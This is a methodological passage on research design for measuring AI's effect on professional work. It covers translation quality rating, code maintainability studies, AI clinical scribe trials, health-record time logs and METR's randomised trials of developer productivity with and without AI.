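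How strict a rule is depends on who applies it. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups who judged Russian translations with the same method. Assessors from a large annual evaluation campaign took a median of 34 seconds per segment and marked 0.65 errors per segment. A group with stricter language requirements took about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. The second group also received extra examples of errors, and some of its marks may reflect taste. Still, a rule that allows no marked errors would pass far more texts if the first group applied it. Researchers should test the rule on sample texts with the assessors they plan to use.

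### Blind assessment

Assessors who know which texts involved AI may look harder for mistakes in those texts or forgive more of them. The researcher should therefore remove names, tracked changes and highlights, give all versions the same layout, and present them in random order. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) gave each assessor the anonymous versions in a different order.

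The assessors should be people who did not edit any of the texts in the study. Editors might recognise their own solutions, and they would probably overlook the same errors they missed while editing.

The texts given to raters should include the uncorrected AI output, without a label. If the corrected texts average 88 points, the editors may have improved drafts that would have scored 60, or barely changed drafts that would have scored 87. A study can distinguish these cases only if the same raters also score the drafts.

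Each assessor should judge texts from every condition, because some are much stricter than others. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese-to-English data, one professional gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment and another gave 3.50. If the stricter one had judged only the control texts and the other only the AI texts, the AI would have appeared to cut errors by 44%.

Several people should also judge each text, and the researcher should report how far they agree. In the English-to-Japanese experiment for *Contrastive ESA*, two professional translators who rated the same translation differed by 20 points on average. When assessors saw three translations side by side, the difference fell to 17 points and the time per segment fell from 78 to 54 seconds. But they were no more consistent with their own earlier ratings, and a strong translation slightly lowered the ratings of the translations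 beside it.

Showing translations side by side can also weaken the blinding in a post-editing study. Corrected versions of the same draft share much of their wording, so a translation written from scratch may stand out.

When assessors disagree by 17 to 20 points, a single rating is nearly useless, but the differences largely cancel out over many texts. Errors that all the assessors tend to miss still distort the average, however many people judge each text.

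### Marking errors and giving a rating

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework for marking translation errors by severity and by type, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology and style. Freitag and colleagues assign 5 points to a major error and 1 to most minor ones, so a lower total is better. Minder and colleagues add a critical level of 25 points for errors that make the content completely false or unusable. They also label what each edit did to the machine's version, which let them count missed errors separately from damage to correct passages.

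Error Span Annotation (ESA) is simpler. The assessor marks each error as minor or major, without naming its type, and then rates the whole segment from 0 to 100. In an example from *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used the verb for entering data and scored 70. A sentence in which "chard" had become "lard" and "collards" had become "cabbages" scored 17.

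Suppose two translators correct the same paragraph of a leaflet. One leaves six awkward phrases, and the other writes smoothly but overlooks a missing "not". The ESA ratings in this table are invented.

| | Six awkward phrases | One missing "not" |
|---|---|---|
| MQM, major = 5, minor = 1 | 6 | 5 |
| MQM with a critical level of 25 | 6 | 25 |
| ESA rating | 75 | 20 |

Without a critical severity level, the dangerous version scores slightly better. Freitag and colleagues left that level out because its meaning depends on the context. That is reasonable for comparing systems on news articles, but a study of medical or legal texts needs the critical level.

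MQM totals also grow with the length of the text, so the researcher should divide them by the number of words. ESA ratings avoid this problem and take less time. Kocmi and colleagues report typical times of 34 seconds per segment for ESA and 49 for MQM. They also found better agreement between separate groups using ESA (a correlation of 0.48, against 0.28 for MQM), but the two MQM groups had used different software, which may have lowered their agreement.

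ESA is usually enough for comparing conditions, but MQM is better for finding out what kinds of error the AI introduces. A single score from either method can hide a trade-off. Popov and colleagues had experts rate accuracy and fluency separately, and concluded that the best systems may now be more accurate than human translators but less fluent. AI drafts could likewise make edited texts more accurate but less fluent, and an average of the two ratings might not show this.

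### Automatic scores and planted errors

Automatic scores are especially risky for corrected text because they measure many of the editor's improvements badly. Freitag and colleagues compared the scores available in 2020 with professional judgements of English-to-German translations. The average rank correlation was 0.64 for machine translations alone, but fell to 0.12 when they added human translations. Corrected text contains both machine and human wording.

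Newer scores have similar problems. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) tested three kinds of automatic score. The machine translations scored higher on all three, although readers who agreed with each other usually preferred the human ones. Such a score could fall when an editor makes stiff prose more natural. In the experiment by Sarti and colleagues, the automatic score showed no gain from editing the biomedical texts, but human assessors saw a clear one.

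Automatic scores can also understate serious failures. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) examined translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. Human ratings of the worst passages were 56.7 points below the rest, but COMET fell by only 4.8%. BLEU, by contrast, gave failing scores to nearly perfect translations whose wording differed from the reference. Scores can also understate mistakes in numbers and web addresses, because correcting them changes only a few characters. *LocQE* (2026) therefore subtracts an extra penalty wherever a reviewer had to correct one. Automatic scores can help select texts for closer inspection, but human assessors should supply the main quality result.

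Even good human ratings can fail to show a difference in rare, serious errors. In the experiment by Sarti and colleagues, editors with highlights corrected about two more planted errors each. If each correction raised its segment's rating by 60 points, the average over all 325 segments would rise by less than 0.4 points. Planted errors make such a difference visible because the researcher knows how many there are and where they are.

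Researchers can test the assessors in the same way. Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words. Assessors using ESA marked the nonsense in only 56% of cases, and those using MQM in 76%. The ESA assessors' ratings were more sensitive than their marks, because they rated the intact version higher in 86% of cases. A text with no marked errors may therefore still contain errors.

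### Effort in a second round of revision

Quality can also be measured by how much work a text leaves for the next person. This measure is practical because a company that saves an hour of editing but then spends an extra hour on revision has saved no time.

Zouhar and colleagues measured this in their 2021 experiment on Czech translations. The 17 reviewers worked on the edited texts, mixed with unedited output from one machine translation system and an unedited human translation. They knew that unedited texts might be included, but not which ones. They were told to correct only true errors. The table shows seconds per word and the average severity of the errors that reviewers marked in each sentence.

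| Text | First editor | Reviewer | Total | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from scratch | 6.0 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 0.61 |
| Machine translation, edited | 8.0 | 2.3 | 10.4 | 0.28 |
| Same machine translation, unedited | – | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.83 |
| Human translation, unedited | – | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.59 |

In the first round alone, editing this system's output looks 34% slower than translating from scratch. Including revision reduces the difference to about 10%, because the reviewers made up half of the extra time.

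However, revision effort is an imperfect measure of quality. The unedited human translation took longest to review, although its errors were no more severe than those in the translations from scratch. Reviewers also changed the unedited machine translation less than the translations from scratch, even though they marked more severe errors in it. There were 17 versions of each document and 17 reviewers, so each version probably had only one reviewer. A good text could therefore score badly because its reviewer was slow.

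The experiment doesn't show that a company can skip the first edit, despite the low total for unedited machine translation, because nobody assessed the texts after revision. It does show the risk of predicting total effort from BLEU. Among the eight best-scoring systems, a higher score went with faster editing in the first round but slower revision, and the slowdown was larger than the gain. Revision took about 0.77 seconds more per word for each additional BLEU point. The systems were from 2021, and Zouhar and colleagues had no explanation for the reversal.

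### Extending code written with AI

Much of the cost of software comes after it is written, when somebody else has to change the code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested whether AI assistance makes code harder for others to change. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, and ran from October 2024 to January 2025.

In the first phase, developers submitted 76 solutions that added a feature to a small web application for finding recipes, 39 with AI and 37 without. In the second, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and added another feature without AI. Every solution had to pass a set of automatic tests.

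| Second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |

CodeHealth is a commercial score from CodeScene, where Borg works, that deducts points for patterns known to make code hard to understand. Test coverage is the share of lines that the automatic tests run. None of the differences was statistically significant. A further analysis suggested that code from habitual AI users scored 0.1 points higher on CodeHealth, which is too small a difference to matter much.

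The result is reassuring but weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. The upper end is a slowdown of about 22%. If AI cut the time to write a feature from 100 minutes to 69, but each later change took 122 minutes instead of 100, the second change would cancel the saving. Borg and colleagues had aimed for 128 developers in this phase, and with 75 they could reliably detect only fairly large effects.

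The times are also imprecise. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, and most of them later estimated their working time to the nearest half hour. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase finished. If bad code made people give up, the most troublesome code would be missing from the results.

Random assignment in the second phase ensured that similar developers received both kinds of code, but the developers who had written that code still differed. Those who had used AI were the ones who preferred working with it, and more of them were Java beginners. The same differences affect the first-phase finding that AI users had a 30.7% shorter median time, so Borg and colleagues treat it as an observation and not as an effect of AI.

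CodeHealth can also fail to reflect the work of maintaining more code. It is an average weighted by file size, so adding a large amount of tidy code raises it. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a library, and got the second-highest score of the first phase.

Most participants used assistants that completed code or answered questions in a chat, so the results are weak evidence about agents that write whole features. The design would also work for testing agents, but developers in the second phase should then have their usual tools, since few would now extend agent-written code by hand.

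### When speed and quality move in opposite directions

If AI makes work faster but worse, the researcher should report both results in units that a manager can compare. These figures for 100 texts are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | 100 hours | 67 hours |
| Revision by a second person | 17 hours | 30 hours |
| Total | 117 hours | 97 hours |
| Texts with a critical error after revision | 1 | 3 |

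Editing time falls by 33%, but total time falls by only 17%. The company saves 20 hours and delivers two more texts with a critical error, or one for every 10 hours saved. That may be acceptable for product reviews, but not for dosage instructions. A combined index, such as words per hour multiplied by a quality score, would hide this trade-off in its formula. A difference of two texts in 100 could easily be due to chance, so both the saving and the error rate need a confidence interval.

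The researcher should also plot each editor's change in speed against their change in quality. If most of the additional errors come from a few editors who accepted drafts almost unread, changing how those editors check their work may remove the errors and keep much of the time saved.

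## Randomised trials on professionals' own work

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the texts. In a trial on professionals' own work, people bring tasks they would have done anyway, and random assignment determines whether they may use AI.

Set tasks make it easier to compare professionals working with and without AI. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 17 doctors at Kyoto University Hospital wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for the same six simulated patients. Those who corrected AI drafts took about 59 seconds less per summary than those who wrote from scratch, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more. Differences between patients cannot explain the result, because both groups wrote about the same patients. But the doctors had never met these patients, whereas in a clinic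 they would often know things that the record leaves out.

Professionals working on real tasks can use what they know about their own work. But nobody does the same task twice, so the researcher has to compare tasks of very different sizes. Time is also hard to record, because people stop for meetings, switch between tasks and return to finished work when a colleague asks for changes.

Researchers also need to define the tasks before randomising them. Several earlier trials in software companies counted lines of code or the changes developers submitted. AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, by writing longer code or leading people to split one change into three.

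### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial at METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they already contributed to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for an average of five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

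Each task went through the same steps:

1. The developer described a real piece of work, such as a bug to fix, and split anything likely to take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted the code. Another developer typically reviewed it and could ask for changes.
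5. The developer reported the minutes spent before and after the review.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR provided subscriptions and a half-hour call that included training. On tasks where AI was not allowed, developers could still use search engines, but not autocomplete based on a language model.

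Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The table applies the forecasts and the result to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 (102 to 139) |

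After weeks of work with the tools, the developers' estimate was still 39 minutes too low, and they had the direction of the average effect wrong. They could still usually predict which tasks would take long, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual time. They could also tell where AI would help more, since the slowdown disappeared on the tasks where they predicted the largest savings.

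The forecasts also corrected for a chance difference in task length between the conditions. Random assignment put 136 tasks in the AI condition and 110 in the control condition. The developers had expected the tasks in the AI condition to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the control tasks. The simple averages, which show tasks taking 34% longer with AI, therefore overstate the slowdown. The 19% estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for the forecasts.

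### Why the work took longer

To see how developers spent their time, METR staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. They kept 84 hours after excluding faulty recordings and those that did not match the reported times. When developers were allowed to use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and they were idle somewhat more often. They spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it.

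Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an attempt before deleting all the AI's code. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down, such as which odd-looking line of code kept old data readable. The developers were also already good at the work, which left AI less room to help. They lost more time on familiar kinds of task than on unfamiliar ones, and one who had never used a certain version-control feature thought AI had saved three hours.

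Excessive optimism about the AI, the fifth factor, helps explain how an optional tool could slow developers down, because those who knew about the slowdown could have ignored the tool. Developers may also have used it for reasons other than speed. Some found the work less tiring with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

These explanations are less certain than the overall result, because dividing 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few in each. In one analysis, the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might reverse the slowdown. After publication, a second developer reported a mistake and proved to have had over 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down, and including their tasks reduced the group's estimated speedup to roughly zero.

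The checks for faults in the experiment are more reassuring.

| Possible fault | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers misjudged their working time | Use the length of the recordings | 25% slower, against 24% from reported times for the same tasks |
| Developers used AI when they shouldn't | Watch recordings of 54 control tasks | AI use in 3 |
| Developers abandoned tasks | Keep only developers who finished all their assigned tasks, apart from any they deliberately dropped | 21% slower |
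| Cursor was unfamiliar | Keep only developers with similar editors in both conditions | 24% slower |
| Some code had not yet gone through review | Add an hour to these tasks in one condition and nothing in the other | 14% or 23% slower |

None of these checks can show whether developers did more with AI than the task required. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, though this difference could be due to chance. If the extra code was useful, the slowdown overstates the productivity loss. But if extra work explained the slowdown, developers who said AI had widened their tasks should have been slowed down more than the others, and they were slowed down less.

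### Objections from participants and critics

One participant has said publicly that they withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones that were hard to describe in advance. If AI helps most with such work, the trial understates its value. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair for the tasks developers submitted, but the trial doesn't measure AI's effect on the tasks they didn't submit. This problem became much more serious in METR's second study.

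Critics have also pointed out that hourly pay rewards slow work, but this could have produced the result only if it slowed developers more with AI than without. Becker and colleagues rejected a bonus for each finished task because developers might have split tasks or lowered their standards to earn more.

Another participant was surprised by how long some tasks took. One task, with AI allowed, was forecast to take 30 minutes and took more than four hours. There is no way to know whether it would have taken even longer without AI. Large misjudgements happened both with and without AI, and the confidence interval covers this kind of chance variation. The participant accepted the overall result.

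The objection about parallel work is harder to answer. A developer can now start several AI agents on different tasks and check each one's work while the others run. Each task may then take longer, even if the developer finishes more in a day. The trial allowed people to work on several tasks at once, but its measure, time per task, was not designed for that. A trial of current agents should also count what people finish in a week, with the tasks and their value agreed in advance.

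Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones they used. The 19% slowdown is therefore not an estimate of how AI affects programmers today. Even in 2025 it applied to experts on large projects they knew well, and Becker and colleagues warned against extending it to most developers. The gap between what developers believed and what the study measured is still useful as a lesson about method. It doesn't prove that today's users overestimate their gains, but it shows that experienced professionals can be wrong about them after weeks of use.

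### Allowed AI and used AI

Developers did not prompt an AI model in about 16% of the recorded tasks where they were allowed to, but Becker and colleagues still counted these tasks in the AI condition. This is intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps each task or person in the randomly assigned condition, whatever happens afterwards.

Moving tasks to the control group because developers didn't use AI on them can create a false effect. Suppose each condition has ten easy tasks that take 30 minutes and ten hard ones that take 90, and AI makes no difference to either. Both conditions average 60 minutes. But if developers use AI only for the easy tasks in the AI condition, and the researcher moves that condition's ten hard tasks to the control group, the AI tasks average 30 minutes and the control tasks 70. AI then appears to cut the time by 57%.

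Researchers sometimes give up the protection of random assignment when participants' use of a tool is uneven. *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* randomly assigned 25 clinicians to an AI scribe and 20 to their usual methods. Use varied so much that the researchers later sorted the 25 by how often they had used the scribe, and 12 had used it in fewer than 45% of visits. Frequent users may have had simpler patients or been slower typists, so comparing them with the control group is no longer randomised.

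Studies without random assignment have the same weakness. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* compared visits in which emergency doctors chose to use a scribe with visits in which they did not. Documentation during the shift took an average of 173 seconds with the scribe and 254 without. After statistical adjustment for differences between patients and visits, the estimated saving was 73 seconds, or 28%. The adjustment can account for how urgent a case was, but not for whether the doctor expected the note to be easy to dictate.

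The effect of use can also leave out the time people lose when they decline the AI's help. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a study of AI-drafted replies to patients in which staff started from the draft in 19.4% of cases. Their median response time was 331 seconds when they used the draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch. If these medians behaved like averages, using drafts would save 24 × 0.194 = 4.7 seconds per message overall. That saving would disappear if staff spent about six seconds (4.7 ÷ 0.806) looking at each draft they rejected.

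A manager deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know the effect of access, which includes those six seconds. The effect of use is more relevant to a developer who wants to know how good the drafts are when people accept them.

### Two trials of AI scribes

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles to one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX, or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. The main measure was the change in time spent on notes, based on data from the health-record system.

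| | Nabla | DAX |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with the scribe in use | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| Change in note time against usual care | −9.5% | −1.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | −17.2% to −1.8% | −9.4% to +5.9% |

The 9.5% is the effect of access to Nabla, averaged over all visits. If Nabla had no effect on the 70.5% of visits where it wasn't used, and visits with and without it would otherwise have needed equally long notes, the saving per visit with the scribe was about 32% (9.5 ÷ 0.295). Dividing the confidence interval the same way gives 6% to 58%, so the trial gives only a very imprecise estimate of how much time a physician saves by using the scribe.

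The evidence that Nabla worked better than DAX is borderline. The difference between them is 7.8 percentage points, and its margin of error would be about 7.7 points either way if note times varied equally in all three groups.

Physicians in both scribe groups reported a lower workload than the control group. With DAX, the reported workload was 40 points lower on a 400-point scale, although DAX had no clear effect on note time. Typing less may make the work feel easier without making it shorter. The physicians also knew whether they had a scribe, so pleasure at getting one may have influenced their answers. They reported occasional clinically important inaccuracies with both products.

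*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a Wisconsin trial of an AI scribe with 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. All of them eventually received the scribe, in three waves assigned at random, and those still waiting served as the control group. Before the trial, most typed their notes or used templates, and 12 had human scribes.

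Time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes (0.34 hours) per eight-hour day, with a confidence interval of 15 to 26 minutes. Participants used the scribe for a median of 71% of notes, far more than in Los Angeles. They had to be willing to use it and to complete training before they could join, which may explain part of the difference.

Some results from randomised trials are not based on random assignment. Afshar and Baumann also report that notes written with the scribe matched the final billing diagnoses better than notes written without it, scoring 6.87 out of 10 against 5.94. This comparison groups notes by whether the practitioner used the scribe, so the notes written with it may have come from more straightforward visits.

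The Los Angeles and Wisconsin trials are good evidence that a scribe can save some note-writing time in ordinary clinics, but not that scribes generally do. A review of the wider literature, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence on time savings as low-certainty. Its pooled estimate is a time saving, but the interval also includes a considerable loss of time.

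AI-drafted replies to patients have had less success. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading, did not spend less time replying, and sent longer messages.

### What health-record logs count

Health-record systems routinely log clicks and keystrokes, so researchers can time hundreds of clinicians without installing anything or asking them to remember how long they worked. But because the logs measure activity on the computer, they can miss time spent reading, which is much of the work of checking a draft.

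According to *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, the software company Epic's Signal platform counts time as active while the physician uses the mouse or keyboard, and stops after five seconds without either. This is a strict limit, as those in translation studies were often several minutes. Suppose a physician writes one note from scratch and corrects an AI draft of another, and every pause is longer than five seconds. These figures are invented and, for simplicity, ignore the first five seconds of each pause.

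| Seconds | From scratch | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, clicking and scrolling | 240 | 60 |
| Reading or thinking without touching anything | 40 | 100 |
| Actual time | 280 | 160 |
| Time in the log | 240 | 60 |

The actual saving is 43%, but the log shows 75%. The bias could be smaller if people scroll while they read, and a researcher can measure it by filming a few sessions and comparing the filmed times with the logged ones. Without such a check, a log with a short time limit may overstate how much time AI drafts save.

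*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* measured editing time from when the clinician clicked into the text editor to the last keystroke. This prevents a later phone call from counting as editing. But if a clinician corrects one word at the top of a draft and then reads the rest carefully, none of that reading counts. The study also divided total words by editing time, so a wordy AI draft could raise a clinician's apparent productivity.

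Logs also miss work done away from the record and, in some systems, work on certain screens. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* notes that one widely used log cannot measure time on the board listing all emergency department patients, although this is the second-largest use of the system during a shift. Conversely, typing while a patient talks adds to logged note time without lengthening the appointment. If a scribe takes over that typing, logged note time falls but the physician's workday is no shorter.

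Studies often count "work outside work" separately for this reason. Epic's version counts activity on days without appointments and, on other days, activity more than 30 minutes before the first appointment or after the last. The system then scales the total to eight hours of scheduled patient care so that part-time and full-time physicians can be compared.

Scaling to eight hours of patient time can produce absurd values. A physician who sees patients for half an hour and then spends an hour on old notes gets a figure of 16 hours. Afshar and Baumann found extreme values from this kind of calculation. When they removed the highest 3%, the reduction in work outside work was 0.19 hours and no longer statistically significant. The reduction in note time remained significant after they removed the highest 0.5%, so it is the more trustworthy result.

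Readers often cannot tell how a study defined active time. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* reviewed 58 articles that measured it, and only 34 gave a definition or cited an article that did. A trial report should state the time limit, the screens that count and the treatment of extreme values.

### Assigning tasks, people or teams

METR randomised tasks, while the scribe trials randomised people. The unit of randomisation determines what a trial can measure and how many participants it needs.

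| Unit | Works well for | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Time on separate tasks, with few participants | People may carry over what they learn, or withhold tasks |
| Person | Weekly output, workload, burnout | Lasting differences between people |
| Team | Tools that change shared work | Too few teams |

Randomising tasks rather than people puts everyone in both conditions, so a few fast workers cannot distort the result much. However, what people learn with AI can carry over to their control tasks, and they may save those tasks for the hours when they are most alert. METR let developers choose the order of their tasks and could not rule out this timing problem. This kind of trial also cannot measure AI's effect on burnout, because burnout affects a person in both conditions.

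Assigning people avoids most of these problems but takes many more of them. In the emergency-department study, differences between doctors accounted for 39% of the variation in documentation time that remained after adjustment. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with this formula:

design effect = 1 + (visits per person − 1) × share of variation between people

With 20 visits per doctor, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.39 = 8.4. If a trial randomised 100 doctors, their 2,000 visits would give about as much information as 238 independent ones. Measuring each doctor's speed beforehand recovers some of the lost information. Lukac and colleagues balanced the groups on earlier note time and analysed the change from it.

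People can also work in both conditions at different times. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey et al., 2026) used a crossover design to compare two products, one of which saved more time and satisfied clinicians more. In the Wisconsin trial, everyone moved from usual care to the scribe and nobody moved back, so later periods contained more AI use. Improvements in the software or a quiet season could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the scribe. The researchers allowed for this by comparing people already using the scribe with people still waiting for it in the same period. They also monitored the usage data for sudden changes that an update to the scribe might have caused.

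Teams are the right unit to randomise when one person's use of AI changes a colleague's work. METR counted the time developers spent responding to reviews, but not the time their reviewers spent. If AI produces longer code that takes longer to review, the result leaves out the reviewers' extra time. Randomising whole teams and measuring everyone's time would capture it. But with four teams, two in each condition, there are only six possible assignments. The two fastest teams would both be assigned AI one time in six, which could make AI appear to save time even if it had no effect. A company with so few teams would learn more by randomising tasks and recording the reviewers' time as well.

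## Measuring productivity when people will not work without AI

METR's first trial found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In August 2025, METR began a second trial to see whether newer tools had changed this. But many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part and others left some of their tasks out of the trial. When METR published the results in 2026, it said the data did not reliably show how much AI was helping.

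The trial had 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience, ten of whom had been in the first trial. They worked on over 800 tasks from 143 code repositories, and the tasks were proposed and randomised as in the first trial. The table applies the estimates to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval | Minutes with AI allowed |
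|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 (62 to 109) |
| 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 (85 to 109) |

Both intervals are consistent with AI making no difference. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but bases this mainly on conversations with participants. It considers the trial very weak evidence for the size of the improvement.

### Refusals, withheld tasks and unfinished tasks

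One developer from the first trial, invited to join the second, was torn between helping the research and keeping the tools: "I really like using AI!" Others joined but were selective about which tasks they submitted. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had withheld tasks for similar reasons.

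Suppose a group of developers has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on 70 of them and by 60% on the other 30.

average saving = (70 × 5% + 30 × 60%) ÷ 100 = 21.5%

If the developers withhold the 30 tasks on which AI helps most, the study finds a saving of 5%. If they withhold only 15 of them, it finds 14.7%. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around the same 5%. That estimate is correct for the 70 submitted tasks, but not for the developers' work as a whole.

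A researcher can partly correct for this by asking participants to list the tasks they withheld as well. In the example, a researcher who knew that 30 of the 100 tasks were missing could report a range. The overall saving would be 3.5% if AI saved nothing on the missing tasks and 21.5% if it saved 60%. This range is much less precise than a single figure, but it includes the right answer.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true gain. This interpretation holds only if developers can tell where AI helps most. In the first trial they could to some extent, despite their general optimism. Withheld tasks therefore probably include many on which AI helps more than usual.

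Lower pay also contributed to the refusals. METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers were paid less to accept a slow day without AI. METR concluded from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main reason, but the rate and the tools changed together, so the trial itself cannot separate their effects.

Some developers left submitted tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This can bias even the comparison between submitted tasks. Suppose each condition has seven tasks that take one hour without AI and three that take five hours, and AI saves 5% of the time on the short tasks and 60% on the long ones. The ten tasks take 22 hours without AI and 12.65 hours with it, a saving of 42.5%. But if developers abandon the three long tasks in the control condition, the finished control tasks average one hour,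 while the AI tasks average 1.265 hours. AI then appears to increase the average time per task by 26.5%. Adjusting for each task's forecast length, as in the first trial, would correct much of this error.

The finished work was not always comparable either. Some developers said the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and testing they added, depended on whether they could use AI.

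### Several agents at once

Many participants in the second trial used coding agents, programs that edit files and run commands on their own for minutes or hours. Some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, and told METR they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Suppose a developer spends five minutes giving an agent instructions for task A, works on task B for 50 minutes, and then checks the agent's work for five minutes. Without AI, task A would have taken 40 minutes.

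| What the researcher times | With the agent | Without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, from start to finish | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 50% slower |
| Task A, only the developer's attention | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 75% faster |
| Both tasks together | 60 minutes | 90 minutes | 33% faster |

Only the last row matters for the developer's output. Timing only the developer's attention gives a fair picture of task A, but it misses any time the interruption took from task B. Researchers who expect people to run several agents should therefore give them a set of tasks and time the whole set. METR recommends letting participants work on several issues at once, or assigning larger issues that they can divide among agents.

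### Old tasks, new tasks and value

People who have AI also choose different work. If AI can write a small internal tool in ten minutes, a developer may ask for one that nobody would have spent two days writing. Researchers call this task substitution, and it means the question of how much AI helps has more than one correct answer.

METR illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, writing a document takes an hour, and so does writing a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for addition to the shared code. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each type of work, so daily output rises from four documents and four pull requests to four documents and eight pull requests.

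| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks (4 documents, 4 pull requests) | 8 | 6 | 33% |
| New tasks (4 documents, 8 pull requests) | 12 | 8 | 50% |

The gain in value lies between these figures. Timing the old tasks understates it by leaving out the benefit of doing more of the work that AI has made faster, while timing the new tasks overstates it because the engineer would never have spent 12 hours on that combination without AI. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, a gain of 41%.

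gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

The gap widens as AI gets faster at some tasks. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the same method gives gains of 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. METR's survey of technical workers fits this pattern, since respondents reported a larger gain in speed than in value.

The ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce the most value. METR warns that the ordering can fail otherwise. Suppose AI makes no difference to pull requests, but the engineer believes it does and switches to two documents and six pull requests a day. The gains on old and new tasks are both zero, but value falls from 4 to √(2 × 6) = 3.46, a loss of 13%.

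A researcher can choose which of these gains to measure by choosing where the tasks come from. Using tasks from a list written before the team had AI measures the gain on old tasks, which is usually a conservative estimate of the gain in value. Asking people how long last month's work would have taken without AI measures the gain on new tasks, which usually overestimates the gain in value. In METR's trials, developers proposed tasks knowing that they might have to do them without AI, so their tasks probably fell between the two.

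### Short experiments and set tasks

To reduce refusals, METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. People who would refuse to work without AI for three months may agree to do so for two days. Paying 50 developers for 16 hours each would cost $120,000 at $150 an hour, compared with $40,000 at $50 an hour. Higher pay doesn't stop developers from postponing tasks that suit AI until the experiment is over. Researchers can make this harder by drawing tasks at random from a list that existed before participants heard of the study.

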